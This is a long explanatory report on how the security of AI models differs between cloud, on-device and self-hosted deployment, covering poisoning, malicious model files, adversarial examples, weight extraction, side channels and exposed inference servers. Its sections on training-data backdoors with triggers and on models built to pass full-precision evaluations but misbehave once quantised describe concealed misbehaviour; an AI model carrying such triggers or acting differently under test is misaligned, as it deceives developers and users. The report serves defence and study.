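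Where people use an assistant does not always determine who has to fix a flaw. TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* describes an injection attack through notifications on Android phones. Google fixed the flaw on its servers. GitLab (2026) fixed a different flaw in its AI gateway, the component that connects its software to AI models. Customers who ran their own GitLab servers but used the gateway that GitLab hosts did not need to do anything.

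### Data poisoning

Someone who poisons a model's training data often wants to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model can pass them.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and partners from 18 other countries judged in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) that poisoning takes significant effort, partly because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. Earlier experiments had also assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because larger models learn from more text.

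*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and repeated each set-up three times.

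Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, or how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

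With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well. An attacker who can get a few hundred documents into the training data can therefore attack a large model about as effectively as a small one.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If an organisation adapts a model with its own records, a large volume of clean data would not necessarily counteract a few poisoned examples.

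The results are limited to models with up to 13 billion parameters and backdoors that caused simple behaviour, such as gibberish or a switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that commercial models receive later. In one set of experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

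If a backdoor survives, moving the model will not remove it, because it is part of the weights. The trigger is only text, so it can reach an offline phone in a saved document as easily as it can reach a cloud service in a request. CEN-CENELEC's definition of poisoning also covers tampering after training with data that a system retrieves while running. This risk is an exception because it depends on who can write to the database, which may differ between the firm's server and a provider's cloud.

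### Model files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a standard Python format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can add a call that, for example, downloads a program to steal passwords. The call runs as soon as someone loads the file, with the same permissions as the software that loads it. The model may then work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

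Safer formats exist, such as SafeTensors, which stores the numbers and a description of their layout but no instructions to execute. But *PickleBall* (2025), a study of popular models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, found that 21% were available only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Banning pickle files outright would therefore exclude many models that people use, unless someone converted them first.

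Counts of dangerous files vary widely with the definition. According to The Next Web (2026), the security company Protect AI has scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. The same article reports that another company, JFrog, found more than 100 models that could run arbitrary code. Protect AI's count includes files that only look suspicious, so it does not show that attackers have planted 51,700 malicious models.

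Scanners also miss some malicious files. ReversingLabs found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanning had not marked as unsafe. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study from November, lists more malicious models that the platform's scanner had not flagged. Several have names that refer to bypassing a scanner, which suggests that people uploaded them as tests. They are good evidence that a clean scan does not prove a file safe, though they provide little evidence about how often criminals use the method.

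The attack works on any machine that loads the file with vulnerable software. Depending on the machine's location, the attacker could gain the files on a laptop, access to an office network or a foothold in a data centre. Phone apps often come with a model that the developer has already converted and packaged. In that case, the malicious code is more likely to run on the developer's computer than on the customer's phone.

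ANSSI and its partners recommend using secure formats to obtain, store and distribute models, and checking the integrity of model files before loading them. Neither recommendation specifies where the model runs, and each addresses a problem that the other does not. An integrity check detects changes made to a file after its publisher released it, but a file that was malicious from the start will pass. A secure format keeps out executable code, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

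### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The classic case is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice.

A simplified image classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it calculates a score for "stop sign" by multiplying each pixel value *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adding up the results. An attacker who changes each value by a tiny amount ε, in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the total by ε × Σ|*wᵢ*|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large drop in the score. Real networks are more complicated but often respond to small changes in approximately this way.

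An attacker who has the weights can calculate the best direction to change each pixel in. Without them, the attacker can estimate the direction from the system's answers, or develop the attack on a similar model and hope it carries over. The string in RSAC's test is a text equivalent. It looks like gibberish to people but makes the model produce the output the attacker wants.

In a physical adversarial example, the attacker alters the scene itself, for example by putting a printed pattern on a road sign or wearing one on a shirt. The pattern has to work from various distances and angles and in different light, so it is usually larger and easier to see than a change to a digital image. CEN-CENELEC's definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", so a conspicuous pattern might not qualify. Its broader term, model evasion, would still cover the attack.

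Physical attacks are a strong reason for common requirements because the attacker needs no connection to the system. A thief could wear a shirt with a pattern designed to fool the model that analyses a shop's security video. The camera would record the pattern whether the model ran on the camera or in a cloud service. Limiting how often each customer of the cloud service may query the model would not help, because the shop's own camera sends the image.

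However, the route from camera to model can affect whether an attack works. A camera that sends video to the cloud may shrink or compress it first, which can blur a fine pattern that a model on the camera would have received intact. The requirement to withstand manipulated inputs can be the same for both designs, but a result from one may not hold for the other.

### When compression changes the model

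Developers often shrink a model for a phone or office computer through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, a weight of 0.7312 might become 0.75 because the compressed format allows only a few values. The compressed model needs much less memory and usually gives similar answers. But an attacker can exploit the fact that many slightly different original models round to the same compressed one.

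Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, demonstrated the attack on GGUF, a family of formats that Ollama and llama.cpp use. It has three stages:

1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker estimates how far it can move and still round to the same compressed value.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within its range.

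The attacker publishes the resulting model at full precision, where it behaves well. When someone compresses it, rounding largely undoes the third stage and the bad behaviour returns. The person who compresses the model need not intend any harm, and may then share the compressed version with thousands of others.

Earlier work had shown this only for simple rounding methods. The common GGUF methods set the rounding scale from many weights together, so an attacker cannot calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. Egashira and colleagues instead let each weight move only between its original value and its rounded value. This approximation does not preserve every rounded weight, but it preserves enough for the attack to work.

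The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in a common four-bit format. The first three rows each cover a separate attack. The last row gives general knowledge scores for the model in the first row.

| | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
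| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 65.9 | 65.7 | 64.6 |

At full precision, the attacked model produced safer code than the original, so a security test would have made it look like the better choice. The compressed version lost only about one point on general knowledge, so a routine quality check would probably not have revealed the problem. When the attack targeted nine GGUF formats at once, the share of code samples without a detected vulnerability fell to between 11% and 44%, depending on the format.

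The attack worked only partly with two other compression methods, where it produced insecure code but hardly any unwanted mentions of McDonald's. Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression restored the original level of code security. The right amount of noise differed between models, and too much made them less capable, so this defence needs testing too.

All of this required a deliberate attacker, so it does not show that compression alone makes models unsafe. But heavy compression does change what a model can do. In the two-bit format, the general knowledge score fell from about 66 to 53, which Egashira and colleagues attribute largely to the compression itself. Compression this heavy may also make a model less able to refuse dangerous requests, and only testing the compressed version can show whether it has.

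### Common wording, separate tests

For all four attacks, a standard can state the requirement in the same words for every environment. The tests are less portable, because they may depend on the exact model file and the software around it.

| Attack | Requirement for every environment | What to test for each deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Treat outside content as untrusted, and limit what the model can do or send without approval | The complete application, with its own tools, filters and connections |
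| Data poisoning | Record where training data came from, and control who can change them | The model after any fine-tuning or compression, and any database it searches |
| Malicious model files | Use formats that cannot run code, and verify files before loading them | The exact file, and the software that loads it |
| Adversarial examples | Test with manipulated inputs, and limit the harm that a wrong answer can cause | The model in its final format, with the actual camera and image processing |

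If the phone version and the cloud version come from the same training run, the developer can investigate the sources of the training data once for both. Many test results for the model itself also apply to both installations if their model files are identical, which comparing cryptographic hashes will confirm. Results for prompt injection do not transfer if the applications differ. EchoLeak, for example, depended on how one app loaded images, which no test of the model alone would have revealed.

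A compressed file has a different hash from the original, so the original developer's hash cannot be used to verify it. A developer that compresses its own model can test each version and publish a hash for each. If an unknown user of a sharing platform compressed the model, the organisation that installs the file has to test it. Following ETSI's rule about re-running evaluations before use would expose the attack in *Mind the Gap* only if the organisation ran suitable evaluations on the compressed file.

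## What can someone do to a model on a device they hold?

Attackers can use prompt injection and data poisoning against machines they never touch. When a model runs on a phone, in a car or in a sensor, the developer also has to consider the person who holds the device. That person may be a thief or a repairer but is usually the lawful owner. The owner can do things to a phone that no cloud customer can do to the provider's server.

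### Unlimited time with a small file

The owner of a device can take it offline and try as many inputs as they like for months, without the limits a cloud provider can set. They can also install debugging tools, replace the operating system or open the case. If they break the device, they can buy another that runs the same model.

The file they want to copy is also small. 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up about 4 gigabytes, though real files are somewhat larger because they also contain scaling factors for the compressed numbers. Sending 4 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes a little over five minutes.

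An attacker who controls one copy of a model does not automatically control anyone else's. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on phone AI, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider it realistic for an attacker to extract or alter a model on their own phone, because the developer has delivered the file to that phone. They think it is much harder to watch a model running on another person's phone, or to manipulate what that phone's camera and microphone feed into it.

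Some inputs come from strangers, though, and an attacker can test them on their own copy of the model before sending them. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected the small models that Apple builds into its operating systems for tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting battery use. They ran these models on altered inputs and obtained 77,396 results that they could compare with the original answers. In one test, they added invisible zero-width spaces to 20 text messages, and the message filter for Indian English changed its label for 13.

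The iPhone and iPad versions of this filter are identical files, and the altered messages produced the same results on both. A spammer could therefore perfect a message on their own device and expect it to affect the filter the same way on other people's. The researchers measured only the filter's labels, so they do not know how many messages would have ended up in a different folder.

### Reading the model from storage or memory

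The easiest way to copy a model is to find its file and read it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how well phone apps prevented this. It examined 46,753 popular Android apps from US and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

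The researchers checked for encryption by measuring each file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted data look random and score very close to 8, while most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

Encryption often failed as well, because an attacker can read the decrypted copy in the phone's memory. The researchers ran apps with encrypted models, waited for the models to be decrypted and copied them. This worked for 66% of the apps. Many apps had licensed their models from the same suppliers, so the 18 distinct models the researchers captured could affect 347 apps. The researchers deliberately used simple methods and regard their results as a conservative estimate.

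These figures are several years old, but later work has not shown that the problem has gone away. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review from May 2026, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. The review also describes another tool, DeMistify, which automatically writes scripts that let an outsider use the model in an app. DeMistify can bypass obstacles such as licence checks, and it succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

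In the most recent measurement, Agyemang and colleagues examined 1,137 of Apple's own model files and found readable weights in 368 (32%). The other files are not necessarily encrypted, because for compiled models the test looked mainly for weights stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The 32% is not directly comparable with the 41% from 2020, because the earlier study counted Android apps and this one counted files in Apple's operating systems. Leaving a file readable is not always a mistake, since Apple may see little reason to hide, for example, a model that predicts when a phone will finish charging.

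Whether someone can read a model on their device matters more when people rely on that model for protection. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the model that Android uses to blur nude images and used it to craft images that the filter misclassified.

An attacker who can access a model file may still be unable to use the model. Huang and colleagues note that some developers use their own encryption methods and file formats, which an attacker must first understand. Developers can also obfuscate a model by renaming its parts and adding misleading ones, although researchers later found weaknesses in a leading obfuscation tool. A watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model's owner, can help prove a theft but does not prevent it. Developers can also run some or all of the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip whose contents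 are meant to stay secret even from the phone's administrator, as *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes for language models.

A cloud service can meet a requirement to protect confidential weights by never giving them to customers. On a phone, the same requirement usually means making extraction slow and expensive, so a developer who could not tolerate losing a model should think carefully before putting it on devices. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, so its built-in safeguards may not last.

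### Measuring the chip's emissions

An attacker who learns nothing from the software can try a side channel, which is information that leaks through timing, power use or radio emissions instead of through the output. A chip gives off a weak electromagnetic field that varies with the data it processes. An attacker can place a probe close to the chip, record the signal with an oscilloscope, and learn about the model without reading its files.

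Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method to recover weights. A neural network repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. The chip cannot calculate a long sum all at once, so it keeps a running total:

*sⱼ* = *sⱼ₋₁* + *wⱼxⱼ*

Here *xⱼ* is the next input, *wⱼ* is its weight and *sⱼ* is the new total. When the new total replaces the old one, some bits in the chip flip between 0 and 1, and the number of flips affects the signal. For example, going from 5 (binary 0101) to 6 (0110) flips two bits, but going from 5 to 10 (1010) flips four.

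The attacker knows the inputs and the previous total, but not the weight. They try every plausible value for it, about 35,000 for a 16-bit weight, and calculate how many bits each value would flip for each input. The correct value is the one whose predictions best match the measured signals. Once the attacker knows this weight, they can calculate the new total and start on the next weight.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered a model's design, including the type and size of each layer (a stage of the calculation), instead of its weights. They ran each of about 5,500 possible configurations of the first layer on the chip and chose the one whose emissions best matched the target's. They then kept that layer fixed and moved on to the next. They had to work on one layer at a time because two layers together would have about 30 million possible combinations.

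| | *TPUXtract* | *BarraCUDA* |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attacked | Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip, on a Coral development board | The graphics processors of two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano |
| What the researchers recovered | The design of 18 models, with an average accuracy of 99.91%, but no weights | Weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier whose design they already knew |
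| Equipment | A probe on a motorised table, an oscilloscope, and instruments that recognise patterns in the signal | A probe, and an oscilloscope taking 10 billion samples a second |
| Time | About 3 hours per layer | 10 days of measurement on the Nano or 1 day on the Orin Nano, 1 to 2 days to align the signals, then 5 to 6 minutes per weight |

At three hours per layer, the smallest model in Kurian and colleagues' test (28 layers) would take three and a half days, and the largest (242 layers) about a month. Their mistakes were minor, such as identifying a layer with 965 nodes as having 963.

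Extracting weights takes far longer because there are so many of them. At five minutes each, extracting 5 million weights in sequence would take about 48 years, and 8 billion would take about 76,000 years. An attacker can divide the work among many computers, and Horvath and colleagues believe that a well-resourced attacker could extract a model of moderate size. An attacker who could copy a large language model's file from memory in minutes would not use this method.

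Both attacks also took place under favourable conditions. The researchers removed the heat sink in both cases to get closer to the chip. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker could load other models onto the device and, for designs with branches, set chosen weights in the target to zero. For one kind of branch, they also assumed that the attacker would guess the connections correctly. These assumptions are reasonable for an attacker with a development board, but less so for one with a locked commercial product. Nvidia acknowledged the findings in *BarraCUDA* and advised users to prevent physical access, but this advice does not help a developer who needs to protect a model from the device's user.

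The attacks are also getting faster. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the Jetson Orin Nano. They typically needed a few hundred thousand measurements or fewer, compared with millions in the earlier work, because they combined signals from several calculations that use the same weight. From 100 centimetres away and through glass, they also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card running a language model, but they did not extract the model.

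An attacker may not need to measure all the weights. Many companies start from a published model and adapt it with a method called LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of additional weights. The attacker can download the published model and measure only the additional weights. That would take much less time, but nobody in these experiments extracted a complete set of additional weights from a working language model.

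### Changing the model, its rules or its sensors

An attacker who can write to a model's file can change what the model does. Agyemang and colleagues altered 16 bytes in an Apple model that predicts the user's interactions. The change reversed the model's answer for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth.

They did this on a virtual iPhone, a simulation running on another computer, after jailbreaking it to remove Apple's restrictions. An ordinary iPhone keeps such models in a signed, read-only part of its storage, which it verifies at startup. A malicious app cannot normally write there, and an attacker has to control how the phone starts for any change to survive a restart. But the researchers saw no further check when the system loaded the model, so on the jailbroken phone they could replace the weights without triggering a warning.

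This system storage does not protect models in ordinary apps. An attacker can unpack an app, alter its model and repackage it. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. The attacker adds a backdoor to the model, then marks a real sign to trigger it. But to harm anyone else, the attacker has to get the altered app onto that person's phone, and has to work out which of the many weights to change without making the model noticeably worse at its normal work.

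Neither difficulty protects a company that uses the model to check the phone's owner. Sun and colleagues extracted some models for liveness detection, which tests whether a real person or a photograph is in front of the camera. If a bank's app relies on the result from the phone, an owner who alters the model or the surrounding app could pass off a photograph as a live customer. The bank can encrypt the model to make this harder, but repeating important checks on its own server would be safer.

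Field equipment is exposed differently because it often stands unattended and controls machinery. An attacker who knows nothing about neural networks may be able to cause harm by changing one alarm threshold. Attackers can also falsify the software's inputs without changing the software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that incorrect map data could send a robot or vehicle along an unsafe route, and that small errors in sensor data can gradually distort an estimate without setting off an obvious alarm.

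Suppose a controller estimates the pressure in a pipeline and ignores any reading that differs from its estimate by more than 5 psi. It would reject a reading that was suddenly 50 psi too low. But if the controller updates its estimate after each accepted reading, an attacker could lower the readings by another 1 psi every hour. After two days, the estimate would be almost 50 psi too low, and the controller might let the real pressure rise to a dangerous level.

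A digital signature on the model would not reveal this attack, because the model has not changed. The operator would need to compare the readings with another source, such as a second sensor the attacker cannot reach. The Centre also advises operators to test their equipment regularly with false sensor data, malicious changes to settings and deceptive inputs, to confirm alarms and fail-safes still work. The common requirement to detect tampering therefore has to cover more on a pipeline than in a data centre, where an intruder would have to get into the building before touching the hardware.

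### Reasons to keep the model on the device

Running a model on the device exposes the developer's work but can protect the user's data. If an assistant works entirely on the phone, a breach of the provider's servers cannot reveal the user's documents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends local or on-premise processing for sensitive data where a compact model is good enough. This protection is lost if the device secretly sends data elsewhere.

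Someone close to the device may still learn what it is processing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and inexpensive computer, while it ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They first recorded the emissions for 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". They then used new recordings to identify which of the 50 words the model was producing, with 97.2% accuracy.

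In a second attack, the researchers used the signal to estimate the model's internal state just before it chose a token. This let them consider all of its roughly 128,000 tokens, including ones they had not recorded in advance. For those unrecorded tokens, the correct one was among their top 100 candidates in 67% of cases, which is far better than chance but not enough to read a text word for word. They also used the internal state to reconstruct the general meaning of users' prompts.

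The set-up was much simpler than a real conversation. The model gave two-word replies in which the sensitive word always came second, the processor ran at a fixed speed, and the probe sat directly against the circuit board. An attacker would also need a similar device to practise on. These conditions make the attack more plausible against an unattended medical terminal than against a phone in someone's pocket.

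Images can leak in the same way. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images that Google's Edge TPU was processing. They note that such chips often handle medical images and biometric data.

A second advantage of local processing is that it keeps users' data separate. Someone who breaks into a stolen phone may read its owner's prompts and documents but not other customers', whereas a breach at a cloud provider could expose many people at once. To keep this advantage, the developer has to avoid putting the same password or decryption key on every device, since an attacker who extracted it from one could use it against the rest.

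The model's own weaknesses are harder to contain, because an attacker can use one copy to prepare attacks on the others, as *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns. Even a similar model may be enough. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fooled the models in 38 of 53 Android apps by preparing attacks on close imitations. The apps' developers had adapted publicly available models, which made the imitations easier to build. So even if a stolen phone reveals no other users' data, it can help an attacker fool the models on other users' devices.

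Openly released weights are already public, so there is no secrecy to protect. Google's Gemma 4 family includes two versions intended for phones, and anyone can download the Llama model from the Raspberry Pi experiment. A developer who uses such a model unchanged gains little by encrypting it, and can put that effort into protecting users' data and detecting tampering. If the developer has adapted the model with confidential records, the adapted weights may still need protection, both for those records and for the developer's own work.

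## What changes when an organisation runs the model on its own servers?

When a model runs on a shared server, people can use it without having access to its file. The law firm's lawyers could use an assistant on a server in the basement, but only the firm's IT staff could copy the model file. The firm would decide who gets access, and no outside provider would see its case files. It would also have to do the security work that a cloud provider does for its customers.

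### Gains and new duties

The main gain is control over where data go. If the firm runs a model with published weights, neither the lawyers' questions nor the case files have to leave the building. The firm can put the server on a separate part of its network, accept requests only from the lawyers' computers, and use a firewall to stop the server from opening connections to the internet. If a document contained hidden instructions to send the file to a stranger, the firewall would block the transfer even if the model followed them. The lawyers' computers would need similar limits, because in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot the employee's own app sent the data out.

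The firm can also keep its own logs of every request, who made it and which documents the assistant retrieved, whereas a cloud customer sees only the records that the provider shares. ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), which covers AI servers in data centres and at the edge, recommends logging events specific to AI, such as changes to a model's parameters or the deletion of its files. It also recommends making the logs impossible to modify and being able to send copies to another system. The copies are especially useful in a small firm, where a single administrator might otherwise be able to erase the record of their own actions.

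According to the same report, the administrator should disable unnecessary ports and software modules, forbid remote logins with full administrator rights, and give each program as few permissions as possible. They should also back up important settings, fix every known high-risk vulnerability, and keep the network for managing the server separate from the one that carries users' requests. ETSI's baseline does not cover physical destruction, or attacks that take over the whole platform by physical means or by deceiving staff, so the firm needs other guidance on fire, floods and server-room locks.

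### The layers of a self-hosted system

A self-hosted assistant has several layers, often from different suppliers. The table shows a typical arrangement, from the lawyer's screen down to the chip.

| Layer | What it does | Who writes the updates | Who installs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User application | Shows the chat window and checks who the user is | A software company or the firm's own programmers | The firm's IT staff |
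| Data connectors | Fetch case files, emails or database records for the model | The application's supplier or the firm's own programmers | The firm's IT staff, who also decide what each connector may read |
| Inference server | Loads the model and answers requests | An open-source project or a company | The firm's IT staff |
| Model file | Contains the weights | The model's developer, who usually releases a new model instead of repairing the old one | The firm's IT staff, who also have to test the replacement |
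| Accelerator driver | Lets the other software use the AI chip | The chip maker, such as Nvidia | The firm's IT staff, often together with updates to the operating system |

The IT staff appear in every row and have to follow announcements from several suppliers. An update to one layer can break another, for example if a new inference server needs a newer driver, so the staff have good reason to test updates first, which takes time.

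A weakness in a lower layer can defeat the protections above it. Someone who controls the operating system can usually read the prompts and the weights from memory, even if the application checks passwords carefully. An equally common problem is that an administrator secures the application's login page but leaves the inference server underneath open to anyone who contacts it directly.

### Servers left open to the internet

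SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, counted servers running the self-hosting tool Ollama that anyone on the internet could reach. SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they made 7.23 million observations and found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries.

Many of these servers were open only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, though some of those may be home computers that later reappeared under a new address. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. These are more useful targets because an attacker can rely on them to be online.

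The cause is a single setting, the address at which Ollama accepts requests. The default is 127.0.0.1, which means "this computer". An owner who wants to share the model with colleagues can change it to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept requests from every network the machine is connected to. Behind an office firewall, the model may then be reachable only by colleagues. If the machine has a public internet address and no firewall, anyone can use the model without a password unless the owner puts a login system in front of it.

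A stranger who finds such a server can use it to write spam or phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. If the server can also search the owner's documents, the stranger can ask the model for them. SentinelLABS gives the example of asking which API keys (passwords for software) appear in a company's code.

More than 48% of the servers, or about 84,000, advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run commands or fetch data. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, open access and weak authentication the most serious risk it found. A server can advertise this support without having any tools connected, so the number that could do harm is probably lower.

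Ordinary controls would have prevented the exposure. The owner could have kept the default setting, or chosen an address that only the internal network can reach. A firewall that rejects outside requests would have made the mistake harmless, and a login system would have stopped most strangers who got through. An organisation can also regularly scan its own internet addresses from outside to find servers that employees set up without telling anyone.

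If nobody takes these steps, an outsider may be unable to help. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's exposed machine, but there may be nobody with the authority to do that on a home network or a small rented server. The researchers could not classify the networks that nearly a fifth of the servers were on.

### An unsafe pattern copied between inference servers

Careful configuration does not remove flaws in the software. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described the same dangerous pattern in several inference servers. Oligo sells software that detects attacks that exploit such flaws.

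A large model often runs on several chips or machines at once, and the programs on them exchange messages. The affected servers sent these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. The receiving program rebuilt each message with pickle, the Python format that can run code when a program opens it. The connections did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach one could run their own code on the server without persuading its owner to load a malicious model file.

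Oligo Security first found the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project, was vulnerable too. Programmers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects for Max Server.

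Each project then needed its own repair:

- In October 2024, Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that carries data but no instructions.
- In May 2025, vLLM replaced the vulnerable engine with a safer one as the default.
- That month, NVIDIA added a check that each message comes from someone who knows a secret key. This keeps strangers out as long as the key stays secret.
- In June 2025, Modular replaced pickle with another data format.

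When Oligo published its findings, SGLang was only partly fixed and Sarathi-Serve was not fixed at all. Oligo describes these as known problems without a CVE, an entry in the public list of software vulnerabilities that many security teams rely on. ETSI's 2023 report recommends fixing the high-risk vulnerabilities in such lists. An administrator who followed this advice would have fixed vLLM but had no warning about the same code in SGLang.

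Restricting access to the ZeroMQ connections would have helped even before anyone knew about the flaw. They carry messages between parts of the same system, so outsiders never need them, and an administrator can limit them to an internal network. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in use. Other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, so the total is not a count of vulnerable AI systems. The organisation still needs the repair even if it restricts access, because an intruder already inside the network could still reach the connections.

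### What a slow response costs

Both kinds of mistake have become riskier. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models. The tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. According to the NCSC, attackers can now find within minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

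This warning is mainly about exposure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers mostly exploited weak APIs, default or leaked passwords and configuration mistakes rather than software flaws. An open Ollama server is a configuration mistake that installing updates would not fix. The NCSC's advice includes regularly checking what outsiders can reach and planting fake credentials that no legitimate user would touch, so that an attacker who tries one sets off an alarm.

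A week later, the NCSC gave more direct advice on patching, advising organisations to fix vulnerabilities in connected systems "within hours, not days". The UK's AI Security Institute had tested whether AI models could break into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The NCSC cautioned that the result does not show that AI can break into any well-defended organisation, or avoid detection by a capable security team.

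That is a demanding standard for a small organisation. If a supplier releases an urgent update at 7 p.m. on a Friday, an administrator who works office hours won't be there to install it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. The organisation could install updates automatically, accepting that one may occasionally break the assistant, or pay another company to respond outside office hours. It can also make delays less dangerous by keeping the server off the internet, since an attacker would then need to get into the office network before exploiting the flaw.

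### Is on-premise safer?

Many organisations choose their own servers because they distrust the cloud. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) includes an interview with Dave Driggers, the chief executive of Cirrascale, which supplies and manages AI servers. He describes customers who realised that their employees were giving away private information in their prompts. An on-premise server addresses this concern, as an on-device assistant does, because the cloud provider never receives the prompts.

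But the server's location does little to keep out an attacker who arrives over the network. The number of exposed Ollama servers shows that owners commonly leave them open to such attacks, but not that on-premise AI is riskier than cloud AI. Nobody knows how many Ollama servers are properly secured, so there is no failure rate to compare. The count also includes cloud servers, as about 32% of the exposed servers were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies, where customers had presumably rented a machine and installed Ollama themselves. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks. Wherever the machine stood, the person who installed the software had to secure it.

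Flaws in inference servers affect cloud providers too. Oligo's list of companies that have adopted SGLang includes Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services. But a cloud provider that runs the inference server can fix it for all its customers at once, and is more likely to have staff on duty outside working hours.

Running the model on-premise may well be safer for a hospital group with a security team and a server that only its own network can reach. A well-run cloud service would probably give a small law firm with one administrator better protection from outside attackers, but the firm would have to accept that another company handles its clients' documents. Before deciding, the firm should ask who will install an urgent update at the weekend, and who would notice if a colleague changed the server's listening address to 0.0.0.0, which could expose it to other networks.

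### Sites with no outside connection

Some organisations go further and disconnect the system from every outside network, which is called an air gap. The automated attackers the NCSC warns about then have no connection to use. The NCSC recommends taking old systems offline if their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively. An air gap also prevents the model from sending documents out, as does a firewall that blocks outgoing connections, but hidden instructions could still distort a summary.

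Updates have to come in by hand. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes what a customer needs to install Google's software on such a site. In outline, the customer's staff follow these steps:

1. They download the software on a computer with an internet connection.
2. They copy it to a portable drive and carry the drive into the site.
3. They calculate the file's hash and compare it with the expected value.
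4. They upload the software to the disconnected machines.

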